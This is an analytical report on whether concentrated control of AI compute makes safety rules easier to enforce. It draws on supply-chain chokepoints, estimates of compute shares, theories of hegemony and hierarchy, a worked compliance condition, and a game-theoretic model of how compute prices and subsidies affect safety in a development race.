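# Does concentrated control of AI compute make safety rules easier to enforce?

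## Compute, who controls it, and what counts as a safety rule

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes from advanced chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. A developer trains an AI model by running a learning procedure over a large body of data, then runs the finished model each time someone gives it a task. Both stages use compute, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion, about 2 per cent of US GDP.

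A few states, with the United States far ahead, control the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs. A dominant state controls compute that others need and can grant or refuse access to it. A dependent state gets most of its advanced compute or AI models from a dominant state or its companies. Theories of hierarchy between states suggest that this imbalance should make rules easier to set and enforce. A competing view is that dependent states will resist, or look for other suppliers, once the rules seem to serve mainly the state that wrote them.

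### Why governments can control compute

Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to keep from anyone because they are files or ideas, and a person who shares a copy still has the original. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) builds on this difference to argue for governing AI through its hardware. Its argument rests on four properties of compute.

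Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller or a government can physically keep chips from a buyer. It is also countable, since one party can report the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second, and another can check the figure. (The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, a widely used data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia.) Finally, a few firms dominate several steps in making the chips, and output responds slowly to demand, so a buyer refused by one supplier cannot quickly find another.

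These properties give a government much more control over large AI projects than over small ones. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 8,000 chips to train would take 1,000 two years later, and a rule that applied only above a fixed amount of compute could miss it. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some specialised models could be dangerous while using little compute. Controlling chips still gives a government some control over the newest general-purpose models and over how many copies of any model somebody can run at once.

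### The chokepoints and who can veto what

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few actors control and others cannot easily bypass. The AI chip supply chain has at least three.

A few firms design most AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the remainder, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Few of these firms make the chips they design. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, fabricates most of the chips inside AI data centres. Almost all advanced AI chips also go through packaging in Taiwan, the stage that joins processor and memory into a working unit, according to 何 (2026) in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. TSMC in turn depends on lithography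 machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that produce it.

Each of the three governments can therefore block part of the chip supply chain. The United States requires an export licence, a government permission to supply controlled goods abroad, for advanced AI chips bound for many destinations. It also claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made products that rely on American technology, including some made by Taiwanese and Dutch companies. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, and in 2019, under American pressure, it withheld the licence for an extreme ultraviolet machine that a Chinese customer had ordered. Taiwan could in principle stop exports of the chips themselves. But TSMC's largest AI customers are American, so a general stoppage would first hurt Taiwan's chief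 protector, which makes this power hard to use except in an emergency.

China also has a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed for chipmaking, and that more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy come from there. The two countries depend on each other, though unequally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates in its running collection *Geopolitics of AI* that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply.

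Having a company's headquarters or production in a country does not by itself give the government control, Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report*. The report divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where it does the work. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory. The American position is strong because the United States combines company headquarters with a working system of export licences and companies that obey it.

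### How much compute, and in whose hands

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. The American lead is still growing. Epoch reports that the United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number but only 10 per cent of the performance, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

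Other figures measure different things. The widely quoted shares of three-quarters for the United States and 15 per cent for China come from Epoch AI's older count of known computing clusters in May 2025. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats such data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, since outsiders can verify only part of what China has built. The American advantage is about five to one in the May 2025 count and about seven to one in the October 2026 estimate, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. The exact multiple is uncertain, but all of these figures give the United States several times the compute of its nearest rival.

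The American government owns very little of this. Epoch AI found that the private share of AI computing capacity worldwide rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Together with the cluster count, that figure gives a minimum for the private share in the United States. Even if all the clusters outside private hands, 20 per cent of the world total, were in the United States, private owners would still hold 55 of America's 75 percentage points, or nearly three-quarters of the national total. The true share must be higher, because other governments also own clusters.

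Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count, which includes machines they keep abroad. Google holds about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, rent almost all of their compute from companies like these. To use compute as leverage, the US government has to use the law to influence firms whose business is selling compute and whose interests may differ from its own.

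### Dependence on chips, on data centres and on models

A country can rely on a dominant state in three ways, which differ mainly in how fast the supplier can cut it off.

Dependence on chips takes the longest to have an effect. A government that loses its export licences keeps the chips it has already installed, so the loss affects it gradually, as those chips age and competitors buy better ones.

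Depending on cloud data centres means renting compute that is located elsewhere or owned by a foreign company. The researcher Lennart Heim said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode on export controls, that nobody needs the computer in their own basement, because users can dial in remotely. A provider can close an account immediately. Some national counts also leave out rented compute. Epoch AI's figure for the AI compute that Chinese companies own, just over 5 per cent of the world total, excludes whatever they rent from clouds abroad. A machine's location is therefore a poor guide to who benefits from it, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives this caution about its own country rankings. Many American allies rely on rented compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing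 power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

Access to models is the form of dependence that can be cut off most abruptly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude from this that producing states can withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them, offer some protection. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states could run models on machines they control and govern their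 own data. They doubt that more than a handful could train models at the leaders' pace, since the cost of doing so multiplies by two to three and a half every year.

A state may escape one of these dependences and remain in another. For example, a state that builds its own data centre with Nvidia chips no longer relies on foreign-owned facilities, but it still needs American licences for the next generation of hardware.

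### Safety rules and security conditions

The term "AI safety" is used for two kinds of requirement. A safety rule is meant to prevent accidents, dangerous misuse or loss of control of AI, whoever runs the system. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss putting risky training runs under multiparty control, so that no developer could start one on its own. This idea doesn't depend on the developer's nationality. A security condition is meant to keep chips, models or know-how away from the dominant state's rivals. For example, one of CNAS's aims for American policy is to prevent China from gaining access to American and allied compute that could confer a meaningful military or strategic advantage.

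The practical test of a safety rule is whether it would still apply if the party concerned had a different nationality. A limit on risky training runs meets this test because it should bind a laboratory in California as much as one in Abu Dhabi, whereas the purpose of a ban on passing chips to China is specific to China.

Some analysts would say that the distinction is too sharp, because security conditions can also make the world safer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so an AI race led by them would carry a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. That may be right, but a government could meet every condition about keeping chips from China and still let its companies release untested models. Success in enforcing such conditions is therefore weak evidence about whether it could enforce a testing rule. There are also mixed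 cases, such as the June 2026 directive, which reportedly arose from fear of what the models could do in cyberattacks. That is a safety concern, but the restriction was based on citizenship.

### What enforcement consists of

Enforcing a rule means detecting breaches and penalizing them enough that people comply. Compute helps with both, but not equally.

A dominant state can punish violations by refusing further chips, having a cloud provider close an account, or prosecuting the people involved. Sastry and colleagues also consider controls inside the hardware, such as physical limits on how many chips can connect to one another and ways to restrict a chip remotely. These ideas vary widely in readiness, and some still need fundamental research.

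Detecting violations is harder. The main worry so far has been diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a user or country that the licence did not cover. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all China's compute, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The wide range shows how little outsiders can see of the trade. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines one remedy, location verification, which would help regulators work out where a chip physically is.

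Knowing where a chip is would let an inspector detect a breach of a security condition, but would reveal almost nothing about whether the chip's owner had tested a model for dangerous abilities. Checking that requires knowing what the chips are computing, so Sastry and colleagues discuss reports from cloud providers and ways of monitoring workloads that protect privacy. A dominant state could therefore have ample power to punish breaches of a safety rule but be unable to detect them.

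### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a chip deal in the Gulf and to a nuclear inspection regime.

- What did the rule demand? A duty to report, a limit on training and a ban on resale ask very different things of a dependent state.
- Was it for safety? The test of changing the nationality usually settles this, and where it does not, the rule is a mixed one.
- What leverage backed it? This might be chips, cloud services or models, or something unrelated to compute, such as access to a large market.
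- Did dependents comply, bargain, hedge or exit? Hedging means keeping access to the dominant state while building or buying alternatives. Exit means replacing its supply, so that its threats no longer bite. Compliance on paper can hide either of them for years.
- Did the dominant state bind itself? A state that holds its own companies to the rule gives others some reason to believe that the rule is about safety. One that exempts them may still get its way, but it has to rely more heavily on threats.

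## What hegemonic stability theory and hierarchy theory predict

No government stands above states to make them keep their promises, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Hegemonic stability theory holds that one dominant state, the hegemon, can create order by paying for it or imposing it. Hierarchy theory, mainly the work of the political scientist David Lake, adds that weaker states may accept the dominant state's right to command them. Scholars developed both theories to explain trade, money and military protection, so their predictions about chips have to be inferred.

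### A leader that pays and a leader that profits

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger started the debate with *The World in Depression* (1973), in which he argued that the slump of 1929 became so deep and lasted so long because the world economy had no stabiliser. In a crisis, somebody has to keep a market open for unwanted goods, go on lending abroad, and supply cash to banks in a panic. Economists call the benefit a public good, because every country gains whether or not it helped, so each would rather leave the job to others. Britain had done the job before 1914 but could no longer afford it. The United States could afford it but raised its tariffs instead.

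Kindleberger's leader bears more than its share of the cost, but Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin described a less generous leader. Krasner argued in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976) that a large, advanced economy gains from open trade and loses less than small countries do when trade stops. It therefore pushes for openness and can punish small states that refuse. In Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the winners of a great war then write rules that favour themselves. Other states go along partly out of fear and partly because they benefit from the order. Over time the cost of keeping order rises and the leader's advantage spreads to others, until a challenger appears.

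Krasner's own evidence was mixed. He compared the openness of world trade with the distribution of power since 1820 and found a good fit for 1820 to 1900 and 1945 to 1960, but a poor one for 1900 to 1913, the years between the wars and the period after 1960. Between the wars, the United States was strong enough to open markets but chose not to. Similarly, an American compute lead of five or seven to one is evidence that Washington could enforce a safety rule, but little evidence of whether it wants one.

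The two versions also predict different rules. A leader of Kindleberger's kind would pay for safety, for example by holding its own companies to costly tests, because a serious AI accident could hurt people everywhere. If Krasner and Gilpin are right, the leader would put rules that serve its own interests first, which in AI means security conditions.

### Keohane and Snidal reply

Robert Keohane, who named the theory in 1980, disputed part of it in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that an order could outlast the hegemon that built it. He accepted that a hegemon makes it easier to set up international institutions. But once an institution exists, he argued, states have their own reasons to keep it going, because it collects information about who is cheating and saves them from negotiating every bargain from scratch. States that expect to deal with each other for years can also punish a cheat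 by withholding cooperation later.

On this view, the form of an AI rule matters as much as the power of the state backing it. If the United States lost its lead in compute, an agreement with its own inspectors and a common format for reporting large training runs might survive, but a licence condition that a single US department writes and checks probably would not.

Duncan Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that many of the goods in question are not public. A leader can often exclude states that don't contribute, or force them to contribute, so the existence of order is weak evidence that small states benefit from it. He also argued that a few middle powers can supply a public good together if each gains at least as much as it contributes and the group is small enough for each to see that its own defection would make the effort fail.

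The three governments with a veto over the chip supply chain, the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan, look a lot like Snidal's small group, and they can reserve chips for buyers who follow a rule. Refusing a buyer is also easier than most joint tasks, since one veto is often enough. But a small group cannot reserve safety for its members, since a country that ignores the rule still benefits when others prevent an accident.

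### Lake's bargain: order for obedience

Kindleberger, Krasner and Gilpin explain why a leader might want rules. Lake's question is why anyone else would feel bound by them.

Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, accepts that the world as a whole has no government, but argues that one state can still have authority over another. This authority, which he calls relational, comes from an exchange between the two states, whereas most scholars think of authority as conferred by law. The dominant state supplies order, by which Lake means protection from violence, secure property and a reasonable expectation that others will keep their agreements. In return, the subordinate state obeys the commands that this order requires, regards them as rightful and accepts that the dominant state may punish disobedience. Its obligation to obey ends if the protection stops.

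Hierarchy in this sense increases with the number of a state's actions that the dominant state can rightfully regulate. A government might accept an order not to ally with a rival but reject an order to join a war. By the same logic, a government could accept American authority over the resale of American chips but reject American authority over how its own laboratories test their models.

Lake also thinks that a dominant state needs the approval of other subordinates before it can punish one of them effectively. His examples include the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The Organization of American States created an inter-American force within days, and some weeks later the operation became multilateral, under Brazilian command. There were few Latin American troops, but they made the intervention look less like one country's decision.

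In return, the dominant state must help its subordinates often enough that the arrangement seems worth having. Lake notes that the dominant state may still avoid firm promises, so that its subordinates don't start conflicts and count on its help.

Some critics doubt how much consent hierarchy involves. *Embedded authority* (2017) attributes a dominant state's control to informal practices, subtle manipulation and intermediaries who share in its authority. For compute, the obvious intermediaries are the cloud companies that apply American law to foreign customers. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* proposes distinguishing domination from coercion, as republican political theory does. In that tradition, a master who can interfere with a servant at will dominates the servant, even if the master is kind. A state whose data centres depend on licences that another government can revoke without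 explanation is in a similar position, even when the licences arrive on time.

### The test on defence spending

In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) tested the bargain using military budgets. A state that trusts its protector needs a smaller army, so states under American authority should spend a smaller share of GDP on defence. He measured that authority from 1950 to 2000 with two indices, each made of two parts.

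The security index combines:

- the number of American troops in a country relative to its population;
- its lack of independent alliances, calculated as one divided by the number of its allies that are not also American allies. (Each country counts as its own ally, which keeps the divisor at one or more, and a country with no American alliance scores zero.)

The economic index combines:

- the country's exchange-rate policy, on a four-step scale from a floating currency to a currency board or outright use of the dollar;
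- its relative trade dependence, meaning trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the same ratios for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, with negative results set to zero.

Lake scaled the parts so that the highest value in 1995 equals one, added them up, and scaled the totals the same way. In 1995 Panama was the most subordinate country in security and Canada in economics.

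These indices measure authority only indirectly. Lake treats a government's long failure to diversify its trade as tacit acceptance of American influence, so a country that trades with the United States because it is nearby gets the same score as one that believes Washington has a right to command. He also acknowledges that the alliance measure produces false negatives. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel score zero because they had no formal alliance with the United States.

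The main finding was that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their GDP on defence, but only security hierarchy produced the effect. *Rules and Enforcement*, a set of political science course notes, reanalysed Lake's data with a model better suited to skewed spending figures and found the same pattern. The coefficient on security hierarchy was -1.46, with a p-value of 0.004, so a relationship this strong would rarely arise by chance. The coefficient on economic hierarchy was +0.12 (p = 0.61).

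Because the model uses logarithms, a one-point rise in the security index, the distance from no subordination to Panama's level in 1995, is associated with a defence share about 77 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 38 to 91 per cent lower. The same rise in economic hierarchy is associated with a share about 13 per cent higher, with an interval from 29 per cent lower to 81 per cent higher. The economic effect may therefore not be zero, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the security effect.

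According to the notes, Lake had two explanations for the missing effect. His economic measures may have been too crude, or economic subordination may not bring a promise of protection, which would leave a government no reason to cut its army. The second seems more convincing. It also limits what we can infer from the result, since a country could keep a large army and still obey American rules on trade or technology.

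The course notes also report whether countries under American authority start fewer militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force). The predicted chance that a country starts one in a given year falls from as much as 8 per cent at the bottom of the security index to below 1 per cent near the top. On the economic index it falls from 7 per cent to just under 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

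Lake also reports in a footnote that the effects of hierarchy typically stop being statistically significant when he adds an indicator for each region. He attributes this to American authority clustering by region, so that the regional indicators absorb its effect. That may be right, but it means that it is hard to separate the effect of American authority from that of anything else that distinguishes Latin America from the Middle East, such as the number of hostile neighbours a country has.

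### Later tests

Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017) re-examined the question in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, using data from 1950 to 2005. They used the number of American troops in each country and the average number in its neighbours in place of Lake's index. The results depended on the country's relationship with the United States.

Countries not allied with the United States spent less on defence as they hosted more American troops, so long as there were also some American troops nearby. Allies outside NATO did not change their spending. NATO members spent more as they hosted more troops, once the average deployment around them reached about 3,000.

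Allen and colleagues' explanation is that Washington wanted its European allies to share the burden and used its authority to make them spend. This is reasonable, but it makes defence spending an awkward test of obedience, because a low budget counts as evidence of hierarchy in one group of countries and a high budget does in another. Judging whether a state obeyed requires knowing what the dominant state asked it to do.

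Lake's result also has explanations that don't involve authority. DiGiuseppe and Poast, in *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, link alliances with democracies to lower military spending between 1950 and 2001, and argue that this is because democracies are unusually credible allies. *Free Riding Network Effects and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries in dense networks of defence agreements spend less, and attributes this more to efficiency than to free riding.

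Kurz's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *Shared Norms, Hierarchical Maintenance, and International Hierarchy*, used data on American hierarchies from 1950 to 2010 to examine whether sanctions, military interventions and foreign aid were associated with greater compliance. They seldom were, but shared norms were associated with hierarchy.

This evidence probably understates what threats can do, because governments tend to impose sanctions on states that have already defied them, and a threat that works never leads to a sanction. Still, Kurz's finding counts against the idea that a dominant state can readily restore lost obedience through punishment.

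### Is compute more like arms or like ordinary trade?

Dependence on compute is mostly economic, and Lake's effect is missing for economic dependence. But economic goods differ in how hard they are to replace. *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics* (Beardsley, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared trade in heavy weapons with ordinary commercial trade to see whether this matters.

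Beardsley and colleagues used data on arms transfers up to 1999 and an algorithm that sorts states into communities whose members trade mostly with each other. They scored each community by how far a few states dominated its trade, then examined militarised disputes between pairs of countries. Neighbouring states in the same, maximally hierarchical arms community had a risk of conflict more than 50 per cent lower than neighbours in different communities. The effect came from peace among the weaker members, and it remained when the community led by the United States was left out. In commercial trade, states in the same community fought more than states in different ones, and hierarchy made no consistent difference.

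The proposed explanation is switching costs. A country that changes its arms supplier has to retrain its forces and replace spare parts and munitions, and five suppliers account for about 80 per cent of the market. A dominant supplier can use that dependence to restrain its customers, whereas buyers of ordinary goods can go elsewhere. However, the effect of hierarchy was statistically significant in only four of the six ways of defining the arms communities, and the study infers switching costs from the type of goods without measuring them.

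Compute shares some features with weapons. A few firms supply it, and developers have to adapt software written for one company's chips to run on another's. But an installed chip needs much less from its maker than a fighter aircraft does. Rented compute and access to models are more like weapons supply, because the supplier can end them in a day. This suggests that control of compute gives a dominant state more leverage than most trade does.

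It is more doubtful that control of chips gives a state authority in Lake's sense, because chips alone protect nobody from attack. But many buyers of American chips also depend on American forces. Lake lists Qatar and Bahrain among the Gulf states where the United States has secured bases. If such a state obeys a rule about chips, it may be doing so in return for American protection.

### When the dominant state uses its chokepoints as weapons

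The best-known version of the opposing argument is Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. A government with legal power over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that power, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

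Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The panopticon effect helps a government detect breaches, and the chokepoint effect helps it penalise them. Compute gives the United States mainly the chokepoint effect.

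Using a hub for coercion gives states a reason to leave it, even if they were never the target. Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians threatened to cut its banks off from SWIFT, and China launched a cross-border payment system for its currency in 2015. The claim that repeated coercion drives states to leave is a generalisation from cases like these.

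Leaving can be very hard, though. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX so that European firms could trade with Iran despite renewed American sanctions. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Three rich countries with a strong motive could not build a working substitute, mainly because companies feared losing the American market. Coerced states may therefore put great effort into leaving long before they are able to.

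Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) adds that a government concedes less when it expects more conflict with the coercing state, because it worries that giving way now will weaken it in the next dispute. An ally with no such worry concedes more. A dominant state would then get the most from threatening its allies, whose goodwill it also most needs to keep.

### A condition for keeping a rule

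A simple condition brings these arguments together. It is this report's own illustration and comes from none of the works above. Suppose a dependent state must decide whether to keep a rule, and let:

- A be the value of the dominant state's supply;
- O be the value of the best alternative;
- p be the chance of losing access after a breach;
- q be the chance of losing access despite compliance;
- c be the cost of complying.

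A state that complies can expect (1 - q) × A + q × O - c. A state that breaks the rule can expect (1 - p) × A + p × O. Complying is at least as good when

(p - q) × (A - O) ≥ c.

The left-hand side is the dominant state's leverage over another state. It depends on how much worse off that state would be without access, and on how much behaving well improves its chances of keeping access.

| Situation | A | O | p | q | Costliest rule that holds |
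|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable supplier, poor alternative | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Supplier sometimes cuts off compliant states | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Reliable supplier, good alternative | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Unreliable supplier, good alternative | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Arbitrary cut-offs weaken every rule because they lower the reward for complying. If q rises to equal p, compliance no longer improves a state's chances of keeping access, and leverage can't support any rule that is a burden to follow. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models is relevant to q because it affected foreign users who had broken no rule.

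Detection affects p, which is the chance that the dominant state notices a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If it always acts but notices only one breach in ten, p is 0.1, and the costliest rule that holds in the first row falls from 30 to 6. Breaches of a testing rule are harder to notice than chip resale, so the same supply of chips may be enough to enforce a costly security condition but only a cheap safety rule.

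The condition also gives a reason why coercion might drive states to exit. With q at 0.2, a state that obeys every rule still gains 0.2 × 40, or 8 per period, by raising the value of its alternative from 40 to 80, because it falls back on that alternative one time in five. If the alternative costs less than 8 per period, it is worth building as insurance alone. Once the state has it, the state will no longer obey a rule costing 15, which it obeyed before. With a perfectly reliable supplier the insurance is worth nothing, though a state might still build an alternative to escape a burdensome rule.

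Each theory above can be read as a claim about one or two of these terms. Keohane's institutions raise p by exposing cheats and can lower q by tying the leader to agreed procedures. Snidal's small group keeps O low, provided its members don't undercut each other. In Lake's theory, a government that sees a rule as rightful, or as part of an order it values, finds complying less burdensome, so c is small. Farrell and Newman describe a state that can make credible threats now but raises q, and eventually O, by using them.

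The condition covers a single decision by a state that cares only about average outcomes, whereas a government that fears a sudden loss of access would insure itself sooner. It treats p as given, although the dominant state is reluctant to cut off a customer because it would lose sales and might send the customer to a rival. It also omits competition among AI developers, who may cut corners on safety in a race whatever their governments have agreed.

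### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

When a dependent state keeps a rule, this is weak evidence for either theory, because fear, habit, self-interest and respect for authority can all lead a state to comply. The theories make different predictions on more specific questions.

- Concentration: If hegemonic stability theory is right, the growth of the American share of compute should bring more rules and better compliance. If coercion drives exit, the same growth should tempt Washington to use its leverage more often, and hedging should grow along with compliance.
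- Military ties: Lake's theory implies that a state under American protection will comply more readily than an equally dependent buyer of chips without such ties. If only the difficulty of switching counts, the two should behave alike.
- Rules that are hard to check: States that obey out of fear should keep the rules that inspectors can verify and neglect the others. If they accept the dominant state's authority on the matter, they should keep both.
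- American self-restraint: When the United States exempts its own companies from a rule it demands of others, Lake's bargain should weaken even if the supply of chips doesn't change. A pure leverage theory predicts no difference.
- Punishment: Other dependent states should support a cut-off if they think the dominant state had the right to impose it, and stay silent or help the target if they don't. States that the cut-off did not touch are especially informative, because a rush among them to find other suppliers would suggest that they now fear the same treatment.
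- American withdrawal: If Washington drops a safety rule, Kindleberger's argument suggests that the rule will collapse. Keohane and Snidal give reasons to expect that an institution or a few other governments could keep it alive.

Most of these predictions take time to test because new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Compliance in the first year or two of an agreement is therefore consistent with every theory here. Early signs of exit appear in budgets and purchase orders.

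## A model of compute prices and safety

The compliance condition is about whether a state would keep a rule, but a supplier of compute might also affect safety through its prices, without setting any rules. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this possibility. Developers race to build a powerful AI system, and a principal who can influence the price of compute wants the race to end without a disaster. The principal could be a government that taxes or subsidises chips, or a cloud company that gives some customers a discount.

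### How the race works

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and splits it in two. One part, Xp, improves the performance of its system, and the other, Xs, makes the system safer. Two formulas turn compute into results (A, p and q have different meanings here than in the compliance condition):

- performance: p = B × Xp^β
- safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(-θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. If β is 0.5, for example, four times the compute doubles performance. Experiments on neural networks support a power law for performance, but Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence that safety follows a similar law.

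The most important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is zero, performance does not affect s. θ can be negative, for example if customers refuse to buy self-driving cars that are not safe.

The quantity s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so the probability that it does not is s/(1 + s). Odds of 4 mean an 80 per cent chance of safety. In the basic version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance that two developers with odds of 4 are both safe is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. In the other version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

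A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and each developer loses an amount d. If σ is the probability that there is no disaster, a developer in the basic version expects

σ × q - (1 - σ) × d - r × (Xs + Xp).

A developer that moves compute from safety to performance is more likely to win the prize, while its rivals bear part of the added risk. Competition can therefore make everyone less safe.

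Jensen and colleagues could not solve these equations by hand, so they had a computer adjust each developer's choices in response to the others' until no developer could gain by changing its own. Economists call this state a Nash equilibrium. Each of their claims held at all of the many parameter values they checked, but they have no general proof.

### One price for everyone

Suppose identical developers double both kinds of compute. The extra safety compute multiplies s by 2^α, but the extra performance multiplies it by 2^(-θβ). Together they multiply s by 2^(α - θβ), so safety improves only if α is greater than θβ. Developers buy less compute when it costs more, so a higher price for everyone makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that the extra performance would reduce safety more than the extra safety compute would increase it.

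With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If θ is 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds of safety by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so odds of 4 rise to 4.8. If θ is 1.5, the multiplier is 2^(-0.25), or about 0.84, so odds of 4 fall to 3.4.

But developers do not usually scale both inputs equally, so a price change has a smaller effect. The table gives the equilibrium for two identical developers when the price of compute halves from 1 to 0.5. The other values (A = 10, B = 1, d = 1) are invented, and the example is not from Jensen and colleagues. Only the change along each row matters, because θ also affects how hard safety is.

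| θ | Effect on odds of doubling both inputs | Chance of disaster at price 1 | Chance of disaster at price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 10.9% | 11.6% |

When θ is 0.5, cheaper compute leads the developers to buy 1.9 times as much for safety but 2.2 times as much for performance, which offsets some of the gain. When θ is 1.5, they shift towards safety and avoid some of the loss. In both cases, halving the price changes the risk by less than three percentage points.

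Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ. They cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size, which suggests that safety might keep pace. But this is weak evidence about much more powerful systems. A principal who doesn't know θ can't tell whether to tax or subsidise compute.

A principal also cannot easily see how developers split their compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, but that estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

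### An advantage for one developer

Jensen and colleagues find that a principal who can charge developers different prices can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely by giving one developer a large enough subsidy, provided that developers lose something in a disaster (d is above zero). The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that its rivals practically cannot compete, so it no longer needs to spend everything on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

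A moderate subsidy can have the opposite effect. As one developer's price falls from the level its rival pays, safety at first declines unless θ is low, and recovers only when the price is much lower. A government that gave only a moderate subsidy, perhaps because a larger one was too expensive, could leave the world less safe than if it had done nothing.

The result also depends on the prize being fixed. If developers want better systems partly for their own sake, a developer far ahead of its rivals still has a reason to put compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is not strictly true in that case. This is a serious limitation, since AI companies can earn more from a better model even if no competitor is close.

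Jensen and colleagues modelled a moderate subsidy by halving the price of compute for one, both or neither of two developers, one of which was twice as productive at performance. If both can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer, because widening the gap would lead that developer to cut corners on safety. If θ is fairly high, it is better to subsidise the stronger one, which can then afford to be more careful. At the highest values of θ they tested, the best policy was to subsidise neither.

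Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer can backfire for the principal. Suppose one developer, the cautious one, expects to lose twice as much in a disaster as the other. A subsidy for the cautious developer pushes the reckless one to cut its safety spending to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for this. If the reckless developer gets the subsidy, it has less need to cut safety spending, and its cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. When both can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the cautious developer is always worse than subsidising the reckless one. When θ is higher, it can be better, for example if safety is cheap to produce or compute is expensive.

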